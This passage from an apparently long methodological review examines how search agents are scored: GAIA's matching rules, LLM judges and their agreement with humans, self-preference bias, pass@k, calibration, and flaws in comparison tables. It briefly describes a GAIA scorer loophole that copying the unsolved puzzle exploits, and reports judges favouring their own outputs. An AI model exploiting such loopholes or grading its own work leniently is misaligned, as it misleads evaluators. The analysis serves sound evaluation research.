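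- If the reference is a number, the program removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts the rest to a number, and checks that the two are equal. For a reference of 90, "90.0" is correct but "90 participants" is wrong.
- If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both texts at those marks and requires the same number of items in the same order. Capitals and spaces in text items don't matter, but punctuation does.
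- For any other text, the program deletes all spaces and punctuation, ignores capitals, and requires the remaining letters and digits to be identical. It keeps articles, which is why the system prompt forbids them.

Because GAIA's scoring program deletes all spaces, an agent could get full credit on one question by copying the unsolved puzzle. The question gives a string of letters and requires the agent to work out where the spaces go, to produce "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." A user called amedhat pointed this out in a discussion titled *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, and one of GAIA's makers agreed that the team had missed this question when designing the program.

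The list rule can also penalize an agent for following instructions. One of the sample questions in Mialon and colleagues' paper asks for an astronaut's surname and minutes in space, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The reference answer is "White; 5876". An agent that writes "White; 5,876" would score zero, because the program splits at both the semicolon and the comma and finds three items instead of two. Each of these problems is known to affect one question, so neither should change a total score much.

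The table applies the rules to four invented answers.

| Agent's answer | Reference | Is it right? | Exact match | F1 | Contains reference | GAIA's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was completed in 1889 | 1889 | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| March 4, 1990 | March 3, 1990 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Either 1887 or 1889 | 1889 | No | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue Album | The Blue Album | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

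### Language models as judges

None of these rules takes account of meaning. Many researchers therefore use a language model as a judge, which works roughly like this:

1. A program puts the question, the reference and the agent's answer into a prompt.
2. The judge finds the final answer in what the agent wrote and compares it with the reference, often with a short explanation.
3. The judge gives a verdict in a fixed form, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
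4. The program reads the verdict and adds it to the total.

A model that grades answers here is given the reference answer, so it doesn't have to know the answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even Qwen3-4B, a very small model, came close to human graders when given a reference answer. Mialon and colleagues objected to grading by models because the judge would have to be more capable than the system under test, which is a good objection when the judge has no reference answer.

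The prompt sets how strict the judge should be. Krishna and colleagues have the judge check whether the answer contains the meaning and vital facts of the reference answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses almost the same prompt but adds that the reference is always right. BrowseComp's prompt, reprinted in *ToolAnchor* (2026), is stricter. The judge must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer, and must mark an answer wrong for any inconsistency or ambiguity. *ContextBudget* (2026) allows an answer to be more detailed than the reference if the extra details are correct, but its judge receives no source documents and so can only check those details from memory.

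These differences matter for borderline answers, such as Search-R1's "Weezer" where the reference was "The Blue Album". A judge might accept this answer under Krishna and colleagues' prompt if it recognizes that the album is self-titled. It probably shouldn't under BrowseComp's prompt, because accepting the answer would require arguing for a title other than the reference.

Researchers also use judges on GAIA, although it has its own scoring program. *DAGent* (2026) uses one for consistency with its other benchmarks. OpenJarvis' *gaia exact* applies GAIA's rules and falls back on a judge, which can only raise the score. *ToolAnchor* and the *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describe their judge prompts for GAIA as official, but the GAIA leaderboard uses quasi-exact match. Two "GAIA scores" may therefore differ in scoring method as well as in the questions used.

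### How often judges agree with people

Krishna and colleagues compared their FRAMES judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with human markers. The judge's accuracy was 0.96 and Cohen's kappa was 0.889. Kappa corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters when most answers are right or most are wrong. If two markers each call 90% of answers correct at random, they agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa is 0. Krishna and colleagues' figures, 0.96 agreement and a kappa of 0.89, imply a chance agreement of about 0.64, since (0.96 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) is about 0.89. The judge therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the possible improvement over chance.

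Other checks on short answers give similar results. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge agreed with one author on 120 of 124 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 59 of 60 answers.

Judges and people tend to agree less when an answer can be partly right. *ListQA* (2026) compared a judge with people on 3,313 items from list answers and found 92.8% agreement, with a kappa of 0.793. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement on answers to legal questions, but the judge's score was still about ten points too low. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and people accepted 72.0%, mostly because the judge rejected answers that were true but not specific enough.

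Human markers also disagree with each other. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two authors marked the same 235 responses, and the judge agreed with one on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. A validation study with only one marker can't show how much its result depends on that person.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested fixed rules and judges on the same answers. They took 50 questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and had eight models answer them from supplied passages. After discarding questions with faulty references, they had 1,288 answers, which two of the authors divided between them and marked. They then measured how closely each method followed the human marks, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one:

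| Scoring method | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| F1, counting at least 0.5 as correct | 0.40 |
| Judge: Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

Even the weakest judge did better than either rule. But the comparison probably exaggerates how poorly the rules work for search agents. Ho and colleagues' models reasoned before answering and often replied in full sentences. On HotpotQA, one scored 7.1% by exact match and 84.6% with Qwen as the judge. Agents like Search-R1 learn in training to give a short final answer, so the rules lower their scores much less.

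The best judge did well on names and numbers but poorly on occupations, where its correlation with human markers was only 0.35. For example, one question asked what profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted a model's list of five professions that included actor, but the human marker didn't.

### Lenient judges, strict judges and favouritism

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still bias scores in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design judged 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and none fell below 92.7%.

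The judges' errors were much less uniform. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The choice of model mattered even more. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, three OpenAI models erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Reasoning effort made no real difference.

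A judge with 96.5% accuracy would raise an agent's score by 3.5 points if its only mistakes were accepting wrong answers, and lower it by 3.5 points if its only mistakes were rejecting correct ones. Two equally accurate judges could therefore score the same agent seven points apart, which is almost as large as DeepResearcher's 7.2-point lead over R1-Searcher on Bamboogle. Zheng and colleagues used the same judge for both agents, which makes their comparison more reliable than one between scores from different papers, which may have used different judges.

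The 96.5% may also be slightly too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed, and decided only the other 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, their wrong verdict would count as correct.

Weaker judges can differ far more. On Quoref, a reading test, Ho and colleagues had two judges mark the answers of one small model. Qwen accepted 57.9% of them and Llama 80.5%.

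Judges may also favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check whether texts and code met objective criteria. A judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass work that failed a criterion if it had produced the work itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this kind of bias was worst on tasks the judge itself did badly, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

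Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that models showed almost no favouritism towards their own short factual answers. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. For three of four models, this happened in less than 1% of the answers that exact match had marked wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 5.8%, although that model may be a poor judge of all answers. The results probably differ because these judges were given a reference answer. A model that wrongly answered Houston has little basis for accepting that answer when the prompt gives McComb, Mississippi as correct. Still, the test would miss a mild bias that other judges shared.

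Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured a related model, since the answers it judged so leniently came from another Google model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise this possibility, but they had answers from only one company, so they couldn't separate favouritism from general leniency. On FRAMES, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own answers. This probably didn't distort the scores much, because its verdicts matched human judgements 96% of the time, and a judge that accurate can't inflate a score by more than about four points.

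Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduces favouritism but doesn't eliminate it. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of the models it tested gave the same "wrong" answers, which turned out to be valid synonyms missing from the answer key.

### Judges or fixed rules

The best argument for fixed rules is that anyone can repeat the scoring. The same answer always gets the same score, at no cost, and a reader can see why it failed. A judge, by contrast, may be a commercial model that its owner later changes or withdraws. Rules are also adequate for some answers. Every answer in *OMHBench* (2025) is a positive whole number, and exact match, people and four judges gave identical scores on two samples of 300 questions.

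Benchmark makers can try to get the same result by restricting the form of the answer. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally marked "the entire limb" wrong because its answer key read "entire_limb". It kept exact-match scoring but replaced the free-text items with multiple-choice questions. This solved the wording problem, but a guess on a converted item has up to a 25% chance of being correct.

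The argument for using a judge is that most search questions ask for names, titles and phrases, which have many correct forms. A judge also removes most of the advantage that exact match gives to agents trained on it. Search-R1, for example, was rewarded for exact matches, so it learned to give the expected form as well as to find the fact. A model without that training that found just as many facts would score lower under exact match if it wrote "It was completed in 1889" instead of "1889".

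The choice doesn't always affect the conclusions. *A²Search* (2025) scored search agents both ways and found highly consistent results. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, however, DeepResearcher scores lower than one version of Search-R1 on Natural Questions by F1 but higher according to the judge. For answers that are names or phrases, a judge that sees the reference answer is probably the better main measure, as long as the paper identifies the judge model and includes its prompt. Exact match is easy to report alongside it and lets readers see how much of a lead depends on the judge.

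### From single answers to one score

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, but evaluators must decide how to count runs that end without a readable answer. Pagadala and colleagues kept failed runs in the total in their test with supplied evidence, which lowers accuracy. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* leaves out multiple-choice answers that neither its program nor a backup judge can read. If an agent gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 answers are unreadable, its accuracy is 60% by the first method and 67% by the second.

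Agents often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some researchers ask each question k times. They can then report either of two figures:

avg@k = the average, over all questions, of (correct runs / k)

pass@k = the share of questions with at least one correct run

Suppose an agent tries ten questions three times each and 12 of its 30 attempts are correct. Its avg@3 is 40%. Its pass@3 is also 40% if it solved the same four questions every time, but 100% if it solved every question at least once. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the expected pass@3 is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. In general, pass@3 is at least as high as avg@3 and at most three times as high, up to a limit of 100%.

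Avg@k is the relevant figure for someone who uses the agent once. Pass@k measures what the agent could achieve if someone picked out the right answer from each set of attempts, which is often difficult. Guessing also raises pass@k. An agent that flips a coin on yes-or-no questions, which are common in 2WikiMultihopQA, has an expected pass@3 of 87.5% on them.

Pass@k is a generous measure, which makes it useful for finding out what a model might already know. Before training DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues asked the untrained model each question ten times without search and removed the question if any response contained the answer. *GAIA Benchmark*, a results page from Princeton, applies a similar idea across systems. It includes an "any agent" score to indicate how close the benchmark is to being solved, although every individual agent may score lower.

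### Abstention and confidence

Most of these scores give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The difference can matter considerably to a user, who may act on a confident wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepResearcher sometimes declined to answer when it hadn't found the information, and they note that current metrics don't reward this.

Pagadala and colleagues show that models with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. In one small test, they gave five models passages that did not contain the answer, along with a wrong hint. Every model got either 0 or 1 of its 18 responses right, but Qwen3.5 declined to answer in 16, while Nemotron repeated the wrong hint in 10.

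Scoring by accuracy also encourages agents to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the agent was more than 50% likely to be right. The training rewards of Search-R1 and DeepResearcher have the same flaw, since neither penalizes a wrong answer more than declining to answer. A simple remedy is to report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

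Another approach is to have the agent state how confident it is, as BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus (Chen et al.) do. Both report a calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. A program groups answers by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If an agent says it is 80% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 20 right, the gap for that group is 40 points. The program then combines the gaps into one figure.

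GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 69% with the BM25 search engine and 54.7% with a stronger one, so it was badly overconfident with both. OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 12.6% with BM25 and answered 49.3% of the questions correctly. A user could give some weight to o3's stated confidence, but almost none to GPT-4.1's.

Calibration error can't replace accuracy. An agent that got 15% of questions right and always said it was 15% sure would have an error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell which answers to trust. Some agents also can't be compared on this measure. Chen and colleagues don't report calibration error for Search-R1 because its fixed output format has no place for a confidence figure.

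## Comparison tables in method papers

A method paper presents a new way to build or train a search agent. Its main evidence is usually a table comparing the new agent with older ones on several datasets. The agents often differ in more than the method, for example in what they searched or which questions they were trained on.

### The DeepResearcher table

Zheng and colleagues published DeepResearcher in April 2025, and other researchers have since copied rows from its results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 80,000 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, with three quarters from the last two. They tested the agent on these four datasets and on MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, and scored its answers by F1 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

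The table below gives most of their results. In each cell, the first number is F1 and the second is the percentage of answers the judge accepted. A dagger means the agent had trained on that dataset.

| Dataset | One search | Search-o1, web | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 42.0 / 59.6 | 32.4 / 55.1 | 45.4 / 60.0 † | 35.4 / 52.3 | 39.6 / 61.9 † |
| TriviaQA | 68.9 / 75.8 | 58.9 / 69.5 | 71.9 / 76.2 | 73.1 / 79.1 | 78.4 / 85.0 † |
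| HotpotQA | 37.1 / 43.8 | 33.0 / 42.4 | 55.9 / 63.0 † | 44.8 / 53.1 † | 52.8 / 64.3 † |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 24.4 / 24.8 | 30.9 / 37.7 | 44.6 / 47.9 | 59.4 / 65.8 † | 59.7 / 66.6 † |
| MuSiQue | 10.0 / 10.0 | 14.7 / 19.7 | 26.7 / 27.5 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 25.4 / 27.2 | 46.6 / 53.6 | 56.5 / 57.6 | 64.8 / 65.6 | 71.0 / 72.8 |
| PopQA | 46.9 / 48.8 | 38.3 / 43.4 | 43.2 / 47.0 | 42.7 / 43.4 | 48.5 / 52.7 |

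"One search" is a model that answers from the results of a single search, and Search-o1 is an agent that follows written instructions. Neither was trained to search. The other three learned to search by reinforcement learning. DeepResearcher has the highest judge score on all seven datasets.

### How the ranking depends on the metric

F1 and the judge rank Search-R1 and DeepResearcher differently on two of the seven datasets. On NQ, Search-R1 leads DeepResearcher by 5.8 points on F1 but trails by 1.9 on the judge's score. Even the model with one search beats DeepResearcher there on F1. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 leads by 3.1 points on F1 and trails by 1.3 on the judge's score.

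F1 and the judge probably disagree because Search-R1's exact-match reward penalized extra words more than DeepResearcher's F1 reward did. The judge is probably the better measure here, but it puts DeepResearcher ahead by only about ten of 512 questions on NQ and seven of 512 on HotpotQA. Because these margins are small and Search-R1 scores higher on F1, it is safer to treat the two agents as tied on these datasets.

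F1 was also DeepResearcher's training reward, which could give it an unfair advantage on F1 over an agent with no such training. This doesn't seem to have mattered much for the largest gap in the table, since DeepResearcher leads Search-o1 on 2WikiMultihopQA by 28.8 points on F1 and 28.9 with the judge.

In another experiment, the choice of metric did matter. Shen and colleagues added a second model to supervise a search agent. In one version, this supervisor writes a plan before the agent starts. After they trained the planner with a reward based on F1, the average F1 over the seven Wikipedia datasets rose from 43.7 to 45.9, but the share of answers that a judge accepted fell from 49.4% to 48.3%. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would conclude that training had improved the planning.

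The choice of metric also affects which kind of untrained supervision scores best. Shen and colleagues' main method is "steering", in which the supervisor sends the agent short notes while it works. Untrained steering scores higher than untrained planning on F1 (44.5 to 43.7) but lower on the judge's assessment (48.7 to 49.4). Shen and colleagues write that the judge's results follow the same trend as F1. That is true of trained steering, which is clearly ahead on both measures, but not of the planner.

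### What else differed between the agents

Search-R1 searched a local copy of Wikipedia, while DeepResearcher searched the web. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes DeepResearcher's lead more impressive, because the web is noisier and Search-R1 had direct access to the collection that contains the answers. But the web can also make a question easier, since a commercial search engine may find better pages than a small local one.

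The DeepResearcher paper reports results for Search-o1 with and without web access, which allows a rough check. Search-o1 scored 15.2 points higher with web access on Bamboogle and 8.4 higher on TriviaQA, but slightly lower on NQ and MuSiQue. DeepResearcher leads Search-R1 by 15.2 points on Bamboogle and 8.8 on TriviaQA, so web access could account for nearly all of its advantage on those two datasets. The check is rough because the web version of Search-o1 could also open full pages, and because a trained agent may benefit more or less from the web than an untrained one.

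On 2WikiMultihopQA, DeepResearcher leads Search-R1 by 18.7 points, but web access added only 4.9 points to Search-o1's score. Training data is a better explanation for the gap than web access, because DeepResearcher had trained on this dataset and Search-R1 hadn't. R1-Searcher, which had also trained on it, comes within 0.8 points of DeepResearcher.

Among the four datasets that Zheng and colleagues call in-domain, DeepResearcher's lead is largest on TriviaQA, the only one on which no rival had trained. It leads the best trained rival by 5.9 points there, and by 1.9, 1.3 and 0.8 points on the other three, where at least one rival had also trained. The label "in-domain" describes DeepResearcher's training, but a reader could easily assume that it applies to every agent in the table.

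None of the agents had trained on the three remaining datasets, so training data can't explain these results in the same way. DeepResearcher leads the next-best trained agent by 5.7 points on PopQA, 7.2 on Bamboogle and 1.0 on MuSiQue, where that agent is a second version of Search-R1. These rows are the most useful for judging DeepResearcher, although the environments still differ.

Search-R1 and DeepResearcher were also trained with different rewards. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compares rewards on the same 7B model. After training for exact matches, the model's answers contained the reference answer in 39.7% of cases on average, compared with 60.6% after training for F1. Nearly all of the difference came from 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle. Search-R1 was trained for exact matches, so it may have scored lower than DeepResearcher for this reason, regardless of what either agent was searching.

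Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the live web is "a fundamental requirement" for strong research agents. The table doesn't include the comparison needed to support this, between two versions of DeepResearcher that differ only in where they were trained and are both tested on the web.

### Where the headline figures come from

The DeepResearcher abstract reports improvements of "up to 28.9 points" over prompt-based agents and "up to 7.2 points" over other agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single dataset.

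DeepResearcher leads Search-o1 by 28.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset DeepResearcher had trained on. Its lead over the same version of Search-o1 averages 18.3 points on the four in-domain datasets and 12.7 on the other three. The 12.7-point average is a better estimate of what a user with new questions might gain. Even that may be too high for simple questions, since DeepResearcher beats the model with one search by only 3.9 points on PopQA.

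The 7.2 points are DeepResearcher's nine-question lead over R1-Searcher on Bamboogle, its largest lead over the best trained rival on any dataset. Across the seven datasets, its lead over the best trained rival averages 3.4 points. DeepResearcher's lead is larger when comparing overall averages, where it scores 61.8%, against 55.0% for R1-Searcher and 54.2% for Search-R1. This is because each rival is strong on some datasets and weak on others, while DeepResearcher is good on all of them. The lead in overall average is more informative than either figure in the abstract.

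Reporting a gain in relative terms can also make it sound larger. Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improves on its baselines by 41%. Its average exact match score is 0.431, compared with 0.304 for the model that searches once, a difference of 12.7 percentage points.

### Rerunning and copying rivals' scores

An older agent's score can change a great deal when another group runs it. *R1-Searcher* and Zheng and colleagues both used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and their results for R1-Searcher are as follows:

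| Dataset | In its own paper | In the DeepResearcher table |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.0 | 53.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| MuSiQue | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| Bamboogle | 54.4 | 65.6 |

If the first column had gone into the DeepResearcher table, R1-Searcher would have won on HotpotQA by 10.7 points and on MuSiQue by 2.1. The most obvious difference between the two evaluations is the search tool. In its own paper, R1-Searcher searched a 2019 copy of Wikipedia cut into 29 million short passages. Zheng and colleagues had it search the current English Wikipedia through Bing. The two groups also gave the judge different instructions and may have used different test questions.

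Both columns are valid. The first is closer to the conditions R1-Searcher was trained for, and the second shows how it performs with a search tool it hadn't used in training. DeepResearcher was tested with the same tools it had used in training. The table is therefore better evidence of how these agents perform on the web than of which training method is best.

Many authors copy published scores instead of running the older agents again. This saves money, but it can introduce errors that are hard to spot. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by rewarding each search according to how much closer it brings the agent to a correct answer. The paper lists Search-R1's exact match score on 2WikiMultihopQA as 0.401, the same as its own agent's, but Jin and colleagues originally reported 0.414 for Search-R1. The average that *PiCA* gives for Search-R1 is consistent with 0.414, so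 the 0.401 is probably a copying mistake. With the correct figure, PiCA's agent scores below Search-R1 on this dataset instead of tying with it.

The scores copied into a comparison table can also come from different versions of Search-R1. Jin and colleagues trained four 7B versions, using two starting models and two training algorithms, and their average scores range from 0.350 to 0.431. Liu and colleagues compare PiCA, which averages 0.426, with a version that averages 0.385. That is a fair choice because both agents started from the same instruction-tuned model, but the best published Search-R1 scores slightly higher than PiCA.

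After PiCA, the next-best 7B agent in the table is TIPS, at 0.417. PiCA leads it by 0.9 percentage points, or 2.2% in relative terms. The paper's introduction also gives 2.2%, but its abstract gives 4.4%.

A more reliable approach is to run an older agent and check that the result matches the published one before comparing it with something new. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* with two 3B versions of Search-R1. One scored 2.4 points below its published average and the other 0.5 points above. These close matches give some reason to trust their other measurements. The 2.4-point gap also shows that a careful reproduction can differ from the published average by more than PiCA's lead over TIPS.

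Copied scores are especially hard to interpret when a judge produced them. Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPLANNER*, extended DeepResearcher by making the agent write a plan first and changing how training assigns credit. Their table puts copied scores for DeepResearcher and its rivals, judged by GPT-4o-mini, beside new scores judged by chatgpt-4o-latest. They say they did not check how reliable the new judge was. DeepPlanner averages 67.1% and DeepResearcher's copied scores average 61.8%, but some of that gap may be due to a more lenient judge.

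Fan and colleagues also trained a version of their agent that writes plans but uses the ordinary training method, and it averaged 64.4%. It had the same judge and tools as DeepPlanner, so the 2.7-point difference between them is a much better estimate of what the new training method adds than the 5.3-point difference between DeepPlanner and the copied row.

Their table also has an arithmetic error. It gives one version of Search-R1 an out-of-domain average of 49.5%, although its three scores average 40.0%. A reader who looked only at the averages would wrongly rank it above R1-Searcher on new datasets.

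### What counts as out-of-domain

Researchers apply the label "out-of-domain" in different ways.

MuSiQue is a borderline case of an out-of-domain benchmark for PiCA. Liu and colleagues list it as out-of-domain because they trained the agent on NQ and HotpotQA. But during training, a second model scored each of the agent's searches, and that model had been trained on about 60,000 search records based on MuSiQue, so the dataset influenced the agent indirectly. It would be clearer to report MuSiQue separately from the other out-of-domain sets. The benefit may have been small, since the 3B version of PiCA beats TIPS by 7.3 points on MuSiQue but by more on 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle.

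Shen and colleagues use "in-domain" more loosely. They follow the test procedure of ASearcher, an earlier agent, and train on its 35,000 questions, which combine public multi-hop questions with ones that an agent wrote. They describe all seven Wikipedia datasets as in-domain, including Bamboogle, which most other authors call out-of-domain. They seem to mean that the questions resemble the training data and that the agent searches the same local copy of Wikipedia. Their out-of-domain tests are FRAMES, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 questions that require long searches.

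Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue alone, so the other six Wikipedia datasets are out-of-domain. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new training questions from Wikipedia articles, so only test questions from the same generator count as in-domain for its agents.

| Paper | Training questions | In-domain tests | Out-of-domain tests | Scoring |
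|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA | The same four | MuSiQue, Bamboogle, PopQA | F1 and judge |
| Jin and colleagues | NQ, HotpotQA | The same two | The other five Wikipedia sets | Exact match |
| *R1-Searcher* | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA | The same two | MuSiQue, Bamboogle | Answer contains reference, and judge |
| Liu and colleagues | NQ, HotpotQA, with a reward model trained on MuSiQue | NQ, HotpotQA | The other five, including MuSiQue | Exact match and F1 |
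| Shen and colleagues | ASearcher's mixture | All seven, including Bamboogle | FRAMES, GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch | Mainly F1 in-domain, judge out-of-domain |
| Jayadas and colleagues | MuSiQue | MuSiQue | The other six | Mainly exact match |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions written by a language model | New questions from the same generator | MuSiQue, FRAMES | Judge |

MuSiQue is in-domain in two of these papers and out-of-domain in five, so an "out-of-domain average" in one paper can't be compared with one in another. Shen and colleagues' in-domain tests include all three datasets that Zheng and colleagues use to show generalisation.

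### The kinds of shift

The label also doesn't show how far a test is from the training data. A test can differ from the training data in its topics, number of hops, evidence source, question style, retrieval environment or answer format. The next table compares three tests for an agent trained on NQ and HotpotQA with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The FRAMES and GAIA columns follow the set-up of Xu and colleagues.

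| What can change | 2WikiMultihopQA | FRAMES | GAIA, text questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Little | Little | Yes |
| Number of hops | Slightly | Yes, up to 15 articles | Yes |
| Source of the evidence | No | No, still Wikipedia | Yes, any website |
| Style of the questions | Somewhat, since templates produced them | Yes, with several conditions or a calculation | Yes, including instructions and puzzles |
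| Retrieval environment | No | Slightly, a 2023 copy of Wikipedia | Yes, Google |
| Form of the answer | Little | Sometimes a calculated number | Often a number or a list |

Most out-of-domain results in method papers belong in the first column. Search-R1, PiCA and Jayadas and colleagues' small agent all used the same copy of Wikipedia in training and testing, so only the test questions were new.

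DeepResearcher searched the web in both training and testing, so its table doesn't test how it handles a change of environment either. The only trained agent in that table that changed environments was R1-Searcher, a baseline.

Tests like GAIA change nearly everything at once, so a low score is hard to trace to any one change. In their main results, Shen and colleagues also used different scoring methods for in-domain and out-of-domain tests, so they rescored the in-domain answers with the out-of-domain judge. The gain from trained steering barely changed, from 6.7 points to 6.8, so the scoring method doesn't explain why steering helped more on some tests than others.

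### Whether the gains show general search skill

Zheng and colleagues argue that DeepResearcher learned general skills of reasoning, searching and combining information, rather than merely adapting to its training data. Their main evidence is that it beat every rival on the three out-of-domain datasets. They add that it made more tool calls as training went on, and that the number kept rising for four-hop questions after levelling off for questions with fewer hops. They also describe runs in which the agent planned ahead, checked an answer against a second source, changed its query after a bad result, or declined to answer.

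Other groups' results support part of this argument. The best version of Search-R1 beat the one-search model by an average of 13.3 points on the two datasets it had trained on, NQ and HotpotQA, and by 12.5 on the five it hadn't. Jin and colleagues used the same retriever, collection and number of passages for both models, so this comparison is cleaner than any in the DeepResearcher table. If Search-R1 had only learned the peculiarities of its training datasets, its advantage should have been much smaller on the other five.

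Jayadas and colleagues found that training on one dataset was enough to raise their small model's average exact match score over the seven Wikipedia sets from 0.092 to 0.352 in the best of nine runs. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because they saved the model at regular intervals during training and reported the version that did best on the test questions. Averages over three runs, limited to the same amount of training, ranged from 0.271 to 0.307 depending on the reward. Even so, the improvement is far too large to be explained by choosing the best version.

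It is less clear that the model learned how to search. Before training, Jayadas and colleagues had already raised its exact match score about elevenfold by rewording the prompt, which suggests that much of its early trouble was in following the procedure. Training also taught it to finish its runs. On multi-hop questions, the versions rewarded for exact matches failed to complete 22.8% of their runs, compared with 5.0% for the reward that led to the fewest failures. When the exact-match versions did finish after two searches, the most successful number, they answered slightly more accurately than the others. An agent that learns to stop in time and give a short answer will score higher on every dataset, including those it was not trained on.

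A rough calculation from Jin and colleagues' table points the same way. Their 7B instruction-tuned model averaged 0.181 when it answered directly, with neither search nor training. One search raised this to 0.304. Training on the same questions without a search tool raised it to 0.271. If these two gains simply added up, the result would be

0.181 + (0.304 − 0.181) + (0.271 − 0.181) = 0.394

Search-R1 reached 0.385 from the same starting model. The gains from access to documents and from practice at answering probably overlap, because some questions would benefit from either, so their true combined effect should be below 0.394. Search-R1 may therefore have learned something about searching that neither provides, but the two together could account for much of its improvement.

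The strongest test of general skill is to give an agent trained on Wikipedia questions something quite different. Xu and colleagues did this with three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the published Search-R1 model, one trained on MuSiQue, and one trained on their own computer-written questions. All three had learned to search the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For GAIA and BrowseComp, they used Google instead, without further training. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

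| Training questions | FRAMES | GAIA, text only | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ and HotpotQA (Search-R1) | 26.2 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| MuSiQue | 25.0 | 15.6 | 2.1 |
| Questions written by a language model | 32.3 | 24.0 | 2.6 |

Xu and colleagues see a promising sign that agents can learn on a fixed collection and then use a live search engine. The agents could operate the live engine, since they answered some GAIA questions, but the table can't show whether training helped on these tests because it doesn't include the untrained Qwen model.

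Another paper has a rough substitute for the missing row. Before adding their supervisor, Shen and colleagues ran a search agent based on the same Qwen model, apparently without training it to search. It scored 26.5% on FRAMES and 16.8% on GAIA's text questions, about the same as Search-R1 in Xu and colleagues' tests. Search-R1's scores on these two benchmarks are therefore no evidence that its training helped outside the Wikipedia sets. They don't prove that it didn't help, because the two groups used different instructions, search services and judges. *LexiHorizon* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a trained 9B agent with the model it started from, using the same search engine, tools, budget and judge for both.

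The agent that trained on computer-written questions did better than the other two, by about eight questions on GAIA. One explanation is that its training questions were more like the tests. Xu and colleagues used a language model to label 100 successful searches from each set. They found that 35% of the searches for their own questions involved a calculation and 32% involved reasoning about time, compared with 5% and 8% for MuSiQue. FRAMES tests both kinds of reasoning, so although it counts as out-of-domain, it may be closer to this agent's training than to Search-R1's.

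The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The method revises its training questions over several rounds, and the main results use two. An agent trained on questions from three rounds scored 28.1% on FRAMES, which reduces the method's lead over Search-R1 from 6.1 points to 1.9.

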